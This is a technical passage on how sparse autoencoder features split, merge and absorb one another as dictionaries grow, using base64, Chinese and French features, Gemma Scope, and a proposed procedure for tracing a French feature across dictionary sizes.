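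Activation cosine is also misleadingly low for small pieces. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an ideal split, in which the pieces share the coarse feature's direction, match its activations whenever they fire, and never fire together. The activation cosine between a piece and the coarse feature is then the square root of the piece's share of the coarse feature's total squared activation. A piece with 10% of that total scores only √0.1, or about 0.32, even though it fires only when the coarse feature does.

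Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem with a masked cosine. They computed the activation cosine using only the tokens on which the first feature fires, repeated this with the tokens on which the second fires, and kept the larger result. Suppose a coarse base64 feature has an activation of 2 on 100 tokens. In a larger dictionary, a letter feature takes over 90 of them and a digit feature takes over 10, with the same direction and strength:

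| Pair | Cosine of directions | Cosine of activations | Masked cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse feature and letter feature | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Coarse feature and digit feature | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Letter feature and digit feature | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The masked cosine links both pieces to the coarse feature, whatever their size, but not to each other. In the real dictionaries, the decoder directions are similar but not identical. The encoder vectors, which determine when each feature fires, differ more, and this helps the SAE tell the three kinds of base64 token apart.

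Bricken and colleagues linked two features in their graph when the features' masked cosine exceeded about 0.4. They chose this threshold to keep the graph small enough to read while still showing some of its richness. The threshold is loose. Each feature fires on some fraction of the other's tokens, and if both have constant activations, the masked cosine is the square root of the larger fraction. A value of 0.4 therefore requires an overlap of only 16%. A feature that fired on half of all tokens, regardless of content, would score about 0.71 with any narrow feature, so the two would be linked.

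### Checking coverage and ruling out chance

The finer features linked to a coarse feature may not account for all of it. To check, researchers can calculate the share of the coarse feature's tokens on which at least one finer feature fires, then repeat the calculation weighted by activation, so that missing a strong activation counts for more. In the invented example, the digit feature alone would cover 10% and the two finer features together 100%. Bricken and colleagues judged coverage by eye and reported only that the three base64 features "seem to jointly cover" the original.

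Coverage may get harder as features get narrower. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that average sensitivity in Gemma Scope was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features, but 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of about a million. If each narrower feature misses more of its own cases, together they may miss cases that the coarse feature caught.

The letter and digit features divide base64 by token, while the ASCII feature divides it by string, so a letter in an encoded piece of code could activate two features. The published descriptions differ slightly on whether this happens. According to the thread, the letter feature fires on all base64 strings apart from single digits, but according to the paper, it fails to fire on some strings. If the letter and ASCII features usually fire together, the larger dictionary has added a detail to the base64 feature, but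 if the ASCII feature fires instead of the letter feature, the two cover different strings.

A feature can look like a piece of another even when their dictionaries are the same size. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same data from a tiny story-writing model, changing only the random seed. They matched the dictionaries by dividing each feature's energy among features in the other dictionary, favoring those with similar activations. Two dictionaries each had a feature that responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, almost 99% of the first feature's energy went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second feature's energy. Both dictionaries had 64 features, so a difference in size can't explain this pattern. Some of what looks like splitting between 512 and 4,096 features could therefore be ordinary variation between training runs.

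This objection still partly applies to the base64 split. Bricken and colleagues found a feature similar to the letter piece in their second transformer's 4,096-feature dictionary, with a correlation of 0.85. But a feature that still fired on all base64 could have a correlation of up to about 0.95 with the letter piece if lone digits made up 10% of its energy. The match shows that a base64 feature recurs, but not that the second dictionary also separates out the digits. A matching digit feature would be better evidence of that.

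Some matching methods can't detect splits. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) matches features one-to-one to maximise the total similarity between two dictionaries, which is reasonable when the dictionaries are the same size. In the base64 case, this method would pair the coarse feature with one of its three pieces, and match the other two with unrelated features or leave them unmatched.

Comparing output weights can show the purpose of a split, as it did for the digits, but a correlation over the whole vocabulary is unreliable. Bricken and colleagues found two features, one in each transformer, that fire on abbreviations of the journal name *PLOS ONE* in citations. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their output weights are negatively correlated. Both features strongly promote the full stop that comes next, and the thousands of other weights are mostly noise. Multiplying each activation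 by the feature's weight for the token that actually follows gives a better comparison because it leaves out unlikely tokens.

### Why the links do not form a tree

Bricken and colleagues graphed a group of mathematics and physics features across dictionaries and found that features in one dictionary both split and merge to form the features of the next. A narrow feature can therefore come from more than one broad feature, although the word "splitting" suggests that it comes from only one.

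Part of the graph looks like a tree. The smallest dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which promotes general words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". The dictionary of 16,384 features has narrower versions of this feature. One for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory promotes "gauge" and "Lagrangian".

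Merging occurs because two broad features can overlap. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for "the" and another for physics, and both fire on "the" in a physics paper. A larger dictionary might have a single token-in-context feature for that combination. Both old features would fire on every token that activates the new one, so the masked cosine would link it to both, giving it one parent for the token and another for the context. If the new feature's direction were an equal mixture of the two old directions, and these were at right angles, its cosine with each would be about 0.71.

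The base64 digit feature may also come from more than one feature in the small dictionary, if that dictionary has a general feature for digits. Similarly, a feature for "les" in French news reports could come from a feature for French, one for plural articles like "les", and one for news.

The shape of the graph depends on the linking method. Linking each feature in the larger dictionary only to its nearest neighbour in the smaller one always produces a tree, because every feature then has exactly one parent. Using the masked cosine with a threshold of 0.4 tends to add links, since an overlap of 16% is enough for one, and some of these extra links may join features that happen to fire on some of the same tokens. It would help to know how many features still had two parents at a threshold of 0.8, or an overlap of about 64%.

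### What other kinds of text suggest about when a feature splits

Bricken and colleagues mention features for several other kinds of text, though seldom in more than one dictionary:

| Kind of text | Features at 512 | Features at 4,096 | What distinguishes the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 1 | 3 | Lone digits, other tokens, encoded text |
| Arabic script | not reported | at least 4 | They include one for the prefix "al-" and one for the first bytes of split letters |
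| Hebrew script | not reported | at least 2 | One fires on the first byte of most letters |
| DNA | not reported | 1 | |
| Chinese | 2 | not reported | Complete and incomplete characters |
| French | at least 1 | not reported | |
| German | at least 1 | not reported | |

Chinese has two features even in the smallest dictionary. Many common characters have their own token, but the tokenizer splits others into a first part and a last part. One feature fires on first parts and predicts last parts. The other fires on complete characters and last parts, and predicts a complete character or a new first part. The two features therefore promote mostly different tokens. The base64 features for letters and digits promote nearly the same tokens, and they are still a single feature at 512. This suggests that a context splits at a smaller dictionary size when the predictions after its tokens differ more.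 But Chinese may also be more common than base64 in the training data, which could also make it split sooner.

Rarity alone does not prevent a split. Arabic script is very rare in the training data, yet it has at least four features in the 4,096-feature dictionary. DNA has one, and by the end of a long sequence it is the only active feature. DNA text may vary less, since it has four letters and no prefixes, digits or characters split across tokens. It may also be rarer than Arabic in the data. Counting DNA features in the dictionaries of 16,384 and 131,072 features would help separate these explanations, because if rarity were the only reason, DNA should split once the dictionary was large enough.

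At the other extreme, one dictionary with more than 16,384 but fewer than 131,072 features has over a hundred that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. The word is extremely common, and the nouns that follow it depend on the topic, so the model can benefit from distinguishing many contexts. Features for tokens with no meaning of their own split in a similar way. The smallest dictionaries have features that fire on a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word, and larger ones have many features for "P" in different contexts.

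A feature count that keeps growing with the dictionary doesn't prove that the model has that many features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on small networks with 64 neurons, trained on three simple logic problems that limit how many meaningful features there can be. With a strong enough L1 penalty, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a weak penalty, it kept growing at every size tested, which the paper attributes to splitting. Penalty strengths from these toy problems don't carry over to a language model, so the many base64 features at 16,384 could belong to either case. Repeating the base64 count at several penalty strengths would show how much it depends on the penalty.

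### The missing trace for French

No published account appears to follow the French feature from the dictionary of 512 features into the larger ones. Bricken and colleagues mention it, along with the German one, only because earlier researchers had found similar features. That both exist at 512 shows that French and German are worth representing even in a small dictionary. It doesn't make them less likely to split, because base64 also had a feature at that size, and it split in larger dictionaries.

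French, like "the" and unlike DNA, appears in text on many topics, and the next word depends on the topic. It also has frequent short words, accented letters and words that the tokenizer breaks into pieces. A larger dictionary could therefore divide French by topic, by token or by position within a word, and features for French recipes or French articles could have parents that are not French features. These are predictions from the other cases, and nobody has reported testing them on this model.

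A trace would start with the tokens on which the coarse French feature fires. For each feature in the larger dictionary, it should record the overlap in both directions, because the masked cosine keeps only the larger value. Suppose the coarse feature fires on 1,000 tokens. If a narrow feature fires on 300 tokens, 290 of them among the 1,000, then 97% of its tokens fall within the coarse feature's and it covers 29% of the coarse feature. If a punctuation feature fires on 5,000 tokens, 200 of them among the 1,000, it covers 20% of the coarse feature. That is enough for a masked cosine of about 0.45 and a link in the graph, but only 4% of the punctuation feature's tokens are among the 1,000. The narrow feature is therefore a plausible piece of the French feature, unlike the punctuation feature.

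Anyone can try this on public data. Bricken and colleagues published a browser with examples and output weights for the features in all their dictionaries, including the French feature in the 512-feature dictionary. Neuronpedia hosts dictionaries for a larger model, GPT-2 small. Joseph Bloom released them for studying feature splitting, and they include one with 24,576 features for the residual stream at layer 8.

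## Following language features through wider dictionaries in large models

The base64 split was found in a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, and language features in large multilingual models may behave differently. The closest published test is in an appendix to *SASFT*, which describes a fine-tuning method that reduces unwanted code-switching. The method trains a model to keep, for example, its Chinese features at or below their average pre-activation on text in other languages. This depends on picking the right features, so the appendix checks whether different dictionaries lead to the same choice.

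### The top Chinese and Korean features at two dictionary sizes

The test uses six dictionaries from Gemma Scope. Three have about 16,000 features, with an L0 of 38, 73 and 158, and three have about 65,000, with an L0 of 34, 63 and 124. The researchers ranked the features in each dictionary by the mean-difference score described earlier and kept the top one for Chinese and the top one for Korean. They then calculated the cosine between these features' decoder directions for every pair of dictionaries, in layers 19 to 25. The appendix doesn't name the model, but it must be Gemma 2 2B, the only model for which *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) lists dictionaries of both sizes for all of these layers.

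Six dictionaries form 15 pairs, so seven layers give 105 comparisons for each language. The cosines typically exceed 0.85, and many exceed 0.90. These values are far above chance. In the 2,304-dimensional activation space of Gemma 2 2B, even the closest of 65,536 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given direction. *SASFT* concludes that language features are robust to changes in sparsity and dictionary size, and that they are fundamental properties that SAEs capture whatever their training settings.

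### Why a stable top feature could hide a split

The ranking returns one feature per dictionary, so it can't show whether narrower Chinese features have appeared alongside it. Suppose the smaller dictionary has a Chinese feature with an activation of 10 on 90% of Chinese tokens, for a mean of 9. In the larger dictionary, one feature is active on two thirds of those tokens and another on the rest, both still at 10, so their means are 6 and 3. The ranking would return the first as the top Chinese feature, and the test would compare its direction with that of the original.

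A cosine between 0.85 and 0.90 could mean that a feature has persisted, or that it has split and the match is its largest piece. By the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of two narrow French features, several narrow features could each have a cosine of 0.85 with the coarse feature and only 0.72 with one another. Similar directions also don't guarantee that two features fire on the same tokens, as the base64 features showed.

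The typical values also combine all 15 pairs, six between dictionaries of the same size and nine between dictionaries of different sizes. The three cross-size pairs with similar sparsity (38 and 34, 73 and 63, 158 and 124) are the most informative. If their cosines are as high as those of the same-size pairs, a larger dictionary has little effect on the top feature's direction.

In *SASFT*, fine-tuning with several of the highest-ranked Chinese features reduced switching to Chinese more, and more consistently, than fine-tuning with a single feature, which suggests that the top feature isn't the only one that matters. The additional features could be pieces of a split Chinese feature or features that Chinese shares with Japanese.

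The test also covers a narrow range of dictionary sizes. The base64 feature split into three when the dictionary grew eightfold, from one to eight times the number of neurons. The larger Gemma Scope dictionaries in this test are only four times the size of the smaller ones, which already have seven features for every dimension of the activations. If large models followed the same pattern, a Chinese feature could already have split at a size below the smallest dictionary tested. The ratio of features to dimensions is only a rough guide, because a large multilingual model has far more to represent than a one-layer model. Chinese and Korean are also easy to recognise from their characters, so their stability is weak evidence about French.

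### A ladder of dictionaries for studying splitting

A better test is possible with public data. To study feature splitting, Lieberum and colleagues trained two series of dictionaries on the residual stream, one at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and the other at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Dictionary sizes in each series double from 16,384 to 524,288 features. Each series includes every size at each value of the sparsity coefficient λ, which sets the weight of the penalty on active features. Gemma Scope also has dictionaries of about a million features, but they were trained with a different range of λ and aren't part of either series.

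At a given L0, larger dictionaries reconstruct the activations better. To measure this, Lieberum and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how much the model's loss rose. They caution that some of the extra features in larger dictionaries may only represent frequent combinations of existing features.

They also counted how often each feature fires over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Most features fire less often in larger dictionaries, although a cluster of features that fire extremely often remains at every size. The general decline follows largely from arithmetic, because the average firing rate of a feature is L0 divided by the dictionary size. With an L0 of 50, the average feature fires on one token in 328 in a dictionary of 16,384 features and one in about 10,500 in a dictionary of 524,288. The average would fall this far whether the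 additional features were pieces of old ones or completely new, so the decline is not good evidence of splitting.

Dictionaries trained with the same λ can have different L0. A larger dictionary may lower L0 by using one feature for a combination that previously needed two, or raise it by adding features for details that the smaller dictionary left out. In the *SASFT* comparison, L0 appears to have fallen by 11%, 14% and 22% as the dictionary grew fourfold, assuming the neighbouring values in the two lists share a coefficient. Some of an apparent split could then come from the stricter sparsity. To control for this, one can repeat the comparison with dictionaries chosen for similar L0. This is easy with Gemma Scope, because each dictionary's file path gives its size and average L0, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows.

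The dictionaries also differ in the amount of training data. Those with 16,384 features were trained on 4 billion tokens, and the others in the series on 8 billion. A change between the first two sizes could therefore come from the additional data. Comparing the sizes from 32,768 to 524,288 avoids this problem and still covers a sixteenfold increase.

The Gemma Scope SAEs have another drawback for studying French. Lieberum and colleagues found that, of the text collections they tested, the SAEs did worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suspect this is because the training data was mostly English.

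Newer dictionaries are less suitable for this test. Karne's check with 262,000 features used Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs for Gemma 3. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), these are Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries in one run. The smallest dictionary must reconstruct the activations on its own, so it tends to learn broad features, and every larger dictionary contains it. This gives a broad French feature a better chance of surviving as the dictionary grows, so its survival in these SAEs would be weak evidence about ordinary ones.

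### Splitting and new features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Larger dictionaries can add new features as well as split old ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart among the nearby features of the smallest.

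The dictionaries grew less than their nominal sizes suggest, because many features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. These dead features made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the next and 65% of the largest, which left about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live ones. The number of San Francisco features therefore grew roughly in line with the number of live features. This is one example, found by examining the features around the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, so it can't establish a general rate of splitting.

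Leask and colleagues later separated new features from replacements in Gemma Scope. They added the features of the 32,768-feature dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B one at a time to the 16,384-feature dictionary. A feature whose highest cosine similarity with any existing feature was below 0.4 usually improved the reconstruction, which suggests that it added something new. Features with higher similarities tended to make the reconstruction worse, because they added a direction that the smaller dictionary already supplied.

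### How common a language must be to get a feature

Templeton and colleagues also asked how often a concept must appear in the training data before a dictionary has a feature for it. They looked for features for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each concept's name occurred. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features in the dictionary. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a feature nearly coincided for all three dictionaries.

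If the same relation held for languages, multiplying a language's frequency by the number of live features would indicate whether to expect a feature for it. A result above about 1 would make a feature more likely than not. The table applies this to invented frequencies, assuming that all features are live and that recipes make up one in 200 tokens of each language:

| Kind of text | Tokens per million | 16,384 features | 65,536 features | 524,288 features |
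|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10,000 | 164 | 655 | 5,243 |
| French recipes | 50 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 26 |
| Faroese | 20 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 10 |
| Faroese recipes | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

French would be common enough to have a feature in every dictionary, and French recipes would probably get their own feature as the dictionary grew. Faroese would probably have no feature in a dictionary of 16,384 features but gain one by 65,536, and Faroese recipes wouldn't have one even at 524,288. Comparing only the two smaller dictionaries might then show French splitting and Faroese appearing for the first time, both because the larger dictionary has features for rarer kinds of text.

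We can't predict from the table whether the broad French feature would remain alongside one for French recipes. The relation also comes from concepts with one-word names, whereas a language covers whole passages. A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept can still represent it by combining other features. For example, a feature for French and one for cooking together describe a French recipe, and features for related languages might together describe Faroese.

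### How to follow French through the ladder

The dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B make it possible to follow a French feature through all six sizes, though no published study appears to have done this for any language. The cut-offs below are suggestions.

1. Collect text by topic and genre. Use news, recipes, legal documents, fiction and conversation, each in French, English, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. The English recipes are necessary to tell a feature for French recipes from one for recipes in general. With 50,000 tokens in each combination, a feature that fires on one French recipe token in a thousand would still fire about 50 times. Leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, because the SAEs weren't trained on them.

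2. Choose two series of dictionaries. In one, keep λ fixed at all six sizes. In the other, keep L0 as constant as the available files allow. Add several dictionaries of the same size but different L0, to see how much sparsity alone changes the French features.

3. Find all the French features at each size. The 10% firing threshold that Andrylie and colleagues used would discard the narrow features that matter here. Instead, keep every feature that fires at least 50 times on French and whose specificity, after correcting for the share of French in the text, is at least 80%. Check the selection on separate text, because among half a million features some will pass by luck.

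4. Match the features across sizes. Record the cosine of their directions and the overlap of their tokens in both directions, as in the trace proposed for the one-layer model. A French feature in a larger dictionary whose highest cosine with the smaller dictionary is below 0.4 is probably new.

5. Measure coverage. Calculate the share of the original feature's tokens on which the broadest French feature fires, then the share on which at least one French feature fires. Do this separately for each topic, since a broad feature might keep the news and lose the recipes.

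6. Ablate the broadest French feature alone, then all the French features together, and measure the loss on each language and topic.

7. Repeat the analysis with SAEs trained from different random seeds.

For the ablation step, zeroing is a better test of a split than directional ablation. If the narrow French features share a direction, directional ablation would also remove most of it, which could make a split look like persistence. If the smallest dictionary has two French features and the largest has 60, zeroing the whole group may do more damage in the largest simply because it removes more. As a control, one can zero other features that contribute about as much to the same French text.

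If zeroing the whole French group does little damage, the model may still rely on French information that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Qian and Scherrer measure how much of the activations an SAE captures with

fidelity = 1 − ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖

For example, if the error is 30% as long as the activation, fidelity is 0.7. Larger dictionaries usually have higher fidelity, so the effect of zeroing French features could grow with dictionary size even if the model's use of French stays the same. Reporting fidelity on French text at each size would let readers check for this.

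Comparing seeds requires new training runs, because the public series varies only size and sparsity. These runs needn't use 8 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a default of 500 million for dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features on models that include Gemma 2 2B. According to its subtitle, functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features, so two SAEs with similar scores may still divide French differently. If two seeds at the same size differ as much as two sizes do, the change can't be attributed to dictionary size.

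### Telling persistence, splitting and absorption apart

Suppose the smallest dictionary has one French feature, which fires on 9,000 tokens of the test text. The table shows what the largest dictionary might do with those tokens:

| Outcome | Broadest French feature | All French features together | Effect of zeroing the broadest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 8,800 tokens | 8,900 tokens | About as much damage as zeroing the original |
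| Splitting | 2,500 tokens | 8,700 tokens | Damage mainly where it fires; zeroing the group matches the original |
| Absorption | 7,500 tokens | 8,900 tokens | Little damage on the 1,400 tokens that narrower features have taken over |
| Loss of coverage | 2,500 tokens | 4,000 tokens | Zeroing even the whole group does less damage than zeroing the original |

A broad French feature can persist even if the number of French features changes. The larger dictionary could have 50 features for French recipes, French law and French dialogue, and the broad feature would still persist if it fired alongside them. Zeroing it might then harm the model's predictions less than before, because the narrower features also carry some of the French signal. In that case, the broad feature would still detect French but have less influence on the predictions.

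Gaps in the broad feature count as absorption only if narrower French features fire on the tokens it misses. If it misses 1,500 tokens and a feature for legal French fires on 1,400 of them, absorption is a good explanation. If the misses are scattered and no French feature fires on them, the broad feature has just become less sensitive. Absorption is probably common in larger dictionaries, since *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, found that the absorption scores of Gemma Scope dictionaries got worse between 16,384 and about a million features, though it didn't test this for French.

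There is no sharp boundary between absorption and splitting. A broad feature that covers 9,000 tokens in the smallest dictionary might cover 8,200, 6,900, 4,800, 3,300 and 2,500 in the next five. Comparing the first two sizes would suggest persistence or mild absorption, while comparing the first and last would suggest a split. Comparing all six shows whether the broad feature gradually loses tokens to narrower ones or is replaced by them in a single step.

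## Why a larger dictionary splits a language feature

A broad French feature can disappear from a larger dictionary even if the model still represents French with a single direction. This happens because the training objective penalizes every active feature. A larger dictionary has room for features that each replace two others, and activating one feature instead of two reduces the penalty.

### Ten languages and a hundred topics

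Suppose every text is in one of 10 languages and on one of 100 topics, and all combinations are equally common. The model represents each text as the sum of a language direction and a topic direction. All 110 directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. A French recipe then has the activation vector

x = d_French + d_recipes

A dictionary of 110 features can have one for each language and one for each topic. A dictionary of 1,000 features can instead have one for each combination. The combined direction for French recipes is (d_French + d_recipes)/√2, since dividing by √2 gives it length one, and the feature needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, to rebuild x. Ignoring the SAE's offset, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

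| | 110 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on each text | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations (L1 cost) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Has a French feature | yes | no |

Both dictionaries can rebuild every text, but the one with no French feature has a 29% lower L1 penalty, so training favours it. The penalty would be 50% lower under JumpReLU, which penalises the number of active features directly.

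An SAE's simple encoder can detect the combinations. For French recipes, it can compute √2(d_French + d_recipes)·x − √2 and set negative results to zero, which gives √2 on a French recipe and zero on a French legal text or a German recipe. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect with "red" and "triangle", which an SAE may merge into "red triangle" even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

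The absence of a French feature is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a French direction. In the example, every French text contains that direction, and so does each of the 100 features for French combinations. Each feature has a cosine of 0.71 with d_French, and their average has a cosine of 0.995, because the topics largely average out. A researcher who finds only narrow French features could average their directions and test the result by ablation and steering. With real features, the average would also include anything else that the French texts have in common.

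Dictionaries between the two sizes would have both broad and combined features. Each combined feature saves 0.59 on every text where it fires, so common combinations would get their own features first. The French feature might stop firing on news, then on recipes, then on law, until it covered only rare topics. A French feature that gradually loses tokens as the dictionary grows would fit this account.

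### How narrower features absorb cases from a broad one

Feature absorption occurs when a broad feature stops firing on some of its cases because a narrower feature fires on them instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified it by studying how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letters of words, where the correct answer is always clear. They gave the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" after a few worked examples. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the activations at the word's token, then looked for the SAE feature closest to the probe's direction.

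In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3, one feature seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that word, but a feature for variants of "short" does. This feature's cosine with the probe direction for "starts with S" is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it is about five times as active on this token, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, but had no significant effect once Chanin and colleagues had removed the probe direction from the feature. The "short" feature had therefore taken over the information about the first letter.

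They also proved that absorption lowers the L1 cost in a simple case. Suppose a narrow property, such as being the word "short", occurs only with a broad one, such as starting with S. The two directions are at right angles, and both properties have strength 1. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). When both properties are present, the broad feature's activation is 1 − δ, and the narrow feature's direction includes δ times the broad one. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the expected cost is

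p_both(2 − δ) + p_broad only

This falls as δ rises. The proof exaggerates the reduction because it lets the narrow feature's direction grow longer than one. If the length must stay at one, the penalty when both properties are present is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. Complete absorption therefore reduces the penalty as much as combining French and recipes did.

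For French, the narrow property could be a word such as "aussi". If the dictionary has a feature for "aussi", the French feature can stop firing on that word. One fewer feature then fires each time the word occurs, so common words are the most likely to cause gaps in the French feature. A word such as "table", which French shares with English, should be less likely to cause one, because a "table" feature that included the French direction would wrongly add that direction in English sentences.

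Absorption can also be partial. In one toy model, Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the broad property vary. The broad feature then fired at about 0.2 instead of 1 when the narrow one was also active, and stopped firing only when the broad property was weak. In another, the narrow property occurred without the broad one 5% of the time, and the broad feature fired at 0.67 when both were present. The word "aussi" would similarly occur without French when an English article quotes it. A French feature might fire weakly on "aussi", so a list of the tokens it misses entirely would omit the word. Comparing the feature's average activation on different French words would reveal the weak firing.

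Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main features don't fire at all and one other feature has by far the largest effect. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has already copied the first letter to the position where the model answers. A similar test for French would have the same problem throughout a passage, because the model can infer the language from many other tokens. Ablating the feature for one "aussi" could have little effect even if that feature had absorbed the French direction.

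In some splits, the new features together cover every case the original feature would. In a dictionary for layer 0, for example, one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l and another on tokens that start with a capital L. Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on, and count a split whenever an extra feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. The same method would work for French, with a classifier that predicts whether a token is part of a French passage.

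Absorption may also explain why a narrower feature replaces the main Arabic one on the prefix "al-", which occurs only in Arabic script. One could test this hypothesis by checking whether the direction of the "al-" feature has a component along the main Arabic direction, and whether removing that component stops the "al-" feature from promoting Arabic characters. The gap in the main feature could also help with prediction. The model may need different predictions after "al-" because the rest of a word must follow a prefix, whereas a space or full stop can follow a complete word.

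### Why an optimal dictionary has no hierarchies

The proof covers one simple arrangement of features. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, whatever the data. One consequence is that no feature should fire only when another is active, unless the two have the same direction.

To see why, suppose a dictionary has a French feature and a French-recipe feature that fires only when the French one does. The cosine between their directions is c. Now tilt the recipe direction slightly towards French by adding ε times the French direction, and reduce the French activation to compensate. On a token where the recipe feature has activation z, the French activation falls by εz. The recipe activation rises by about εcz, because its direction became longer and we have to scale it back to length one. The total L1 cost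 changes by

−ε(1 − c)z

This is negative unless c = 1, so the tilt lowers the loss without changing the reconstruction. The tilt works only because the French feature is active whenever the recipe feature is. Otherwise the French feature's activation would have to go below zero on some tokens, and SAE activations can't be negative.

Training can remove the hierarchy by splitting, which replaces the French feature with separate features for French recipes, French law and so on. It can also remove it by absorption, which keeps the French feature but restricts it to French text that the narrower features don't cover. Dorrell points out that absorption is splitting with one category for everything left over.

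Features for different languages don't conflict in this way, because they rarely fire together. Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive features can coexist at any angle if at least half of all tokens activate none of them. French, German and Korean features would probably meet this condition in an SAE trained mostly on English. The French feature therefore splits because of narrower features within French, not because of German or Korean.

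If a dictionary has a French feature but no room for a separate French recipe feature, the optimal French direction must include some of the recipe direction. The French direction in a small dictionary may therefore be a mixture of French and whatever usually accompanies it in the training text. This could partly explain why French directions differ between dictionaries of different sizes.

If a token activates two features with different directions, a single feature that points along their combined contribution gives the same reconstruction with a lower L1 penalty. In the theory, a dictionary that grows without limit can therefore give each token its own feature. Two tokens can share a feature if their activation vectors lie on the same ray, a straight line that starts at the SAE's offset b. Tokens whose activation vectors are very close to b need no feature.

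The texts in the language-topic example lie on 1,000 rays, so splitting would stop at 1,000 features. Dorrell's test for whether an extra feature would help gives the same limit. It compares the length of the remaining error with λ, half the weight α in the training objective. The L1 penalty shortens every activation by λ, so two active features at right angles leave an error of length √2 λ. This is greater than λ, so another feature would help. One combined feature leaves an error of exactly λ, and further features would not help.

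Real activations vary in many more ways, so there could be almost as many rays as tokens. But practical dictionaries are far from this limit. Even the largest dictionaries in the Gemma Scope series described earlier had about 15,000 training tokens for each feature. The theory explains why splitting continues as dictionaries grow, but doesn't predict the size at which a French feature will split.

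Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On text like the SAE's training data, which was mostly English web pages, none of about 14 million pairs of features violated it. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia. For example, a feature for French loanwords, which rarely fires on English text, fired widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a narrower grammatical feature for words such as "as" or "like" fired.

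On its training text, this SAE has a feature that detects loanwords. If someone ran only French text through the SAE, the same feature might look like a broad French feature with a narrower one inside it. An apparent hierarchy could therefore appear simply because the training text contained too little French for the hierarchy to affect the training loss. Checking the same two features on the training text would show whether the hierarchy exists there too.

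The theory's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal. They also apply to an idealised SAE whose activations can take any non-negative values, whereas a real SAE must compute them with its encoder. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs control sparsity in other ways, so they may behave differently.

### When a split gives a shorter description

Sparsity alone favours combining features even when the combination is a coincidence. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that describes the activations in the fewest bits, for a given reconstruction error. An upper limit on the bits per token is roughly

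L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where D is the dictionary size and B is the number of bits for each activation. A larger dictionary may need fewer active features, but it takes more bits to identify each of them. For an SAE on GPT-2 small with 25,000 features and an L0 of 65, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. By the same formula, a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would need about 2,006 bits, although only one feature would be active at a time.

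Their toy case has two features, A and B, that are either on or off. Describing them separately takes H(p_A) + H(p_B) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of something that happens with probability p. Adding a third feature for "both" takes

H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB)

where p_AB is the probability that A and B occur together. Suppose A is French and B is cooking, and each applies to 10% of tokens:

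| Tokens that are both French and about cooking | Two separate features | With a third feature for both |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the rate expected by chance) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 2.5% | 0.938 bits | 0.937 bits |
| 5% | 0.938 bits | 0.859 bits |

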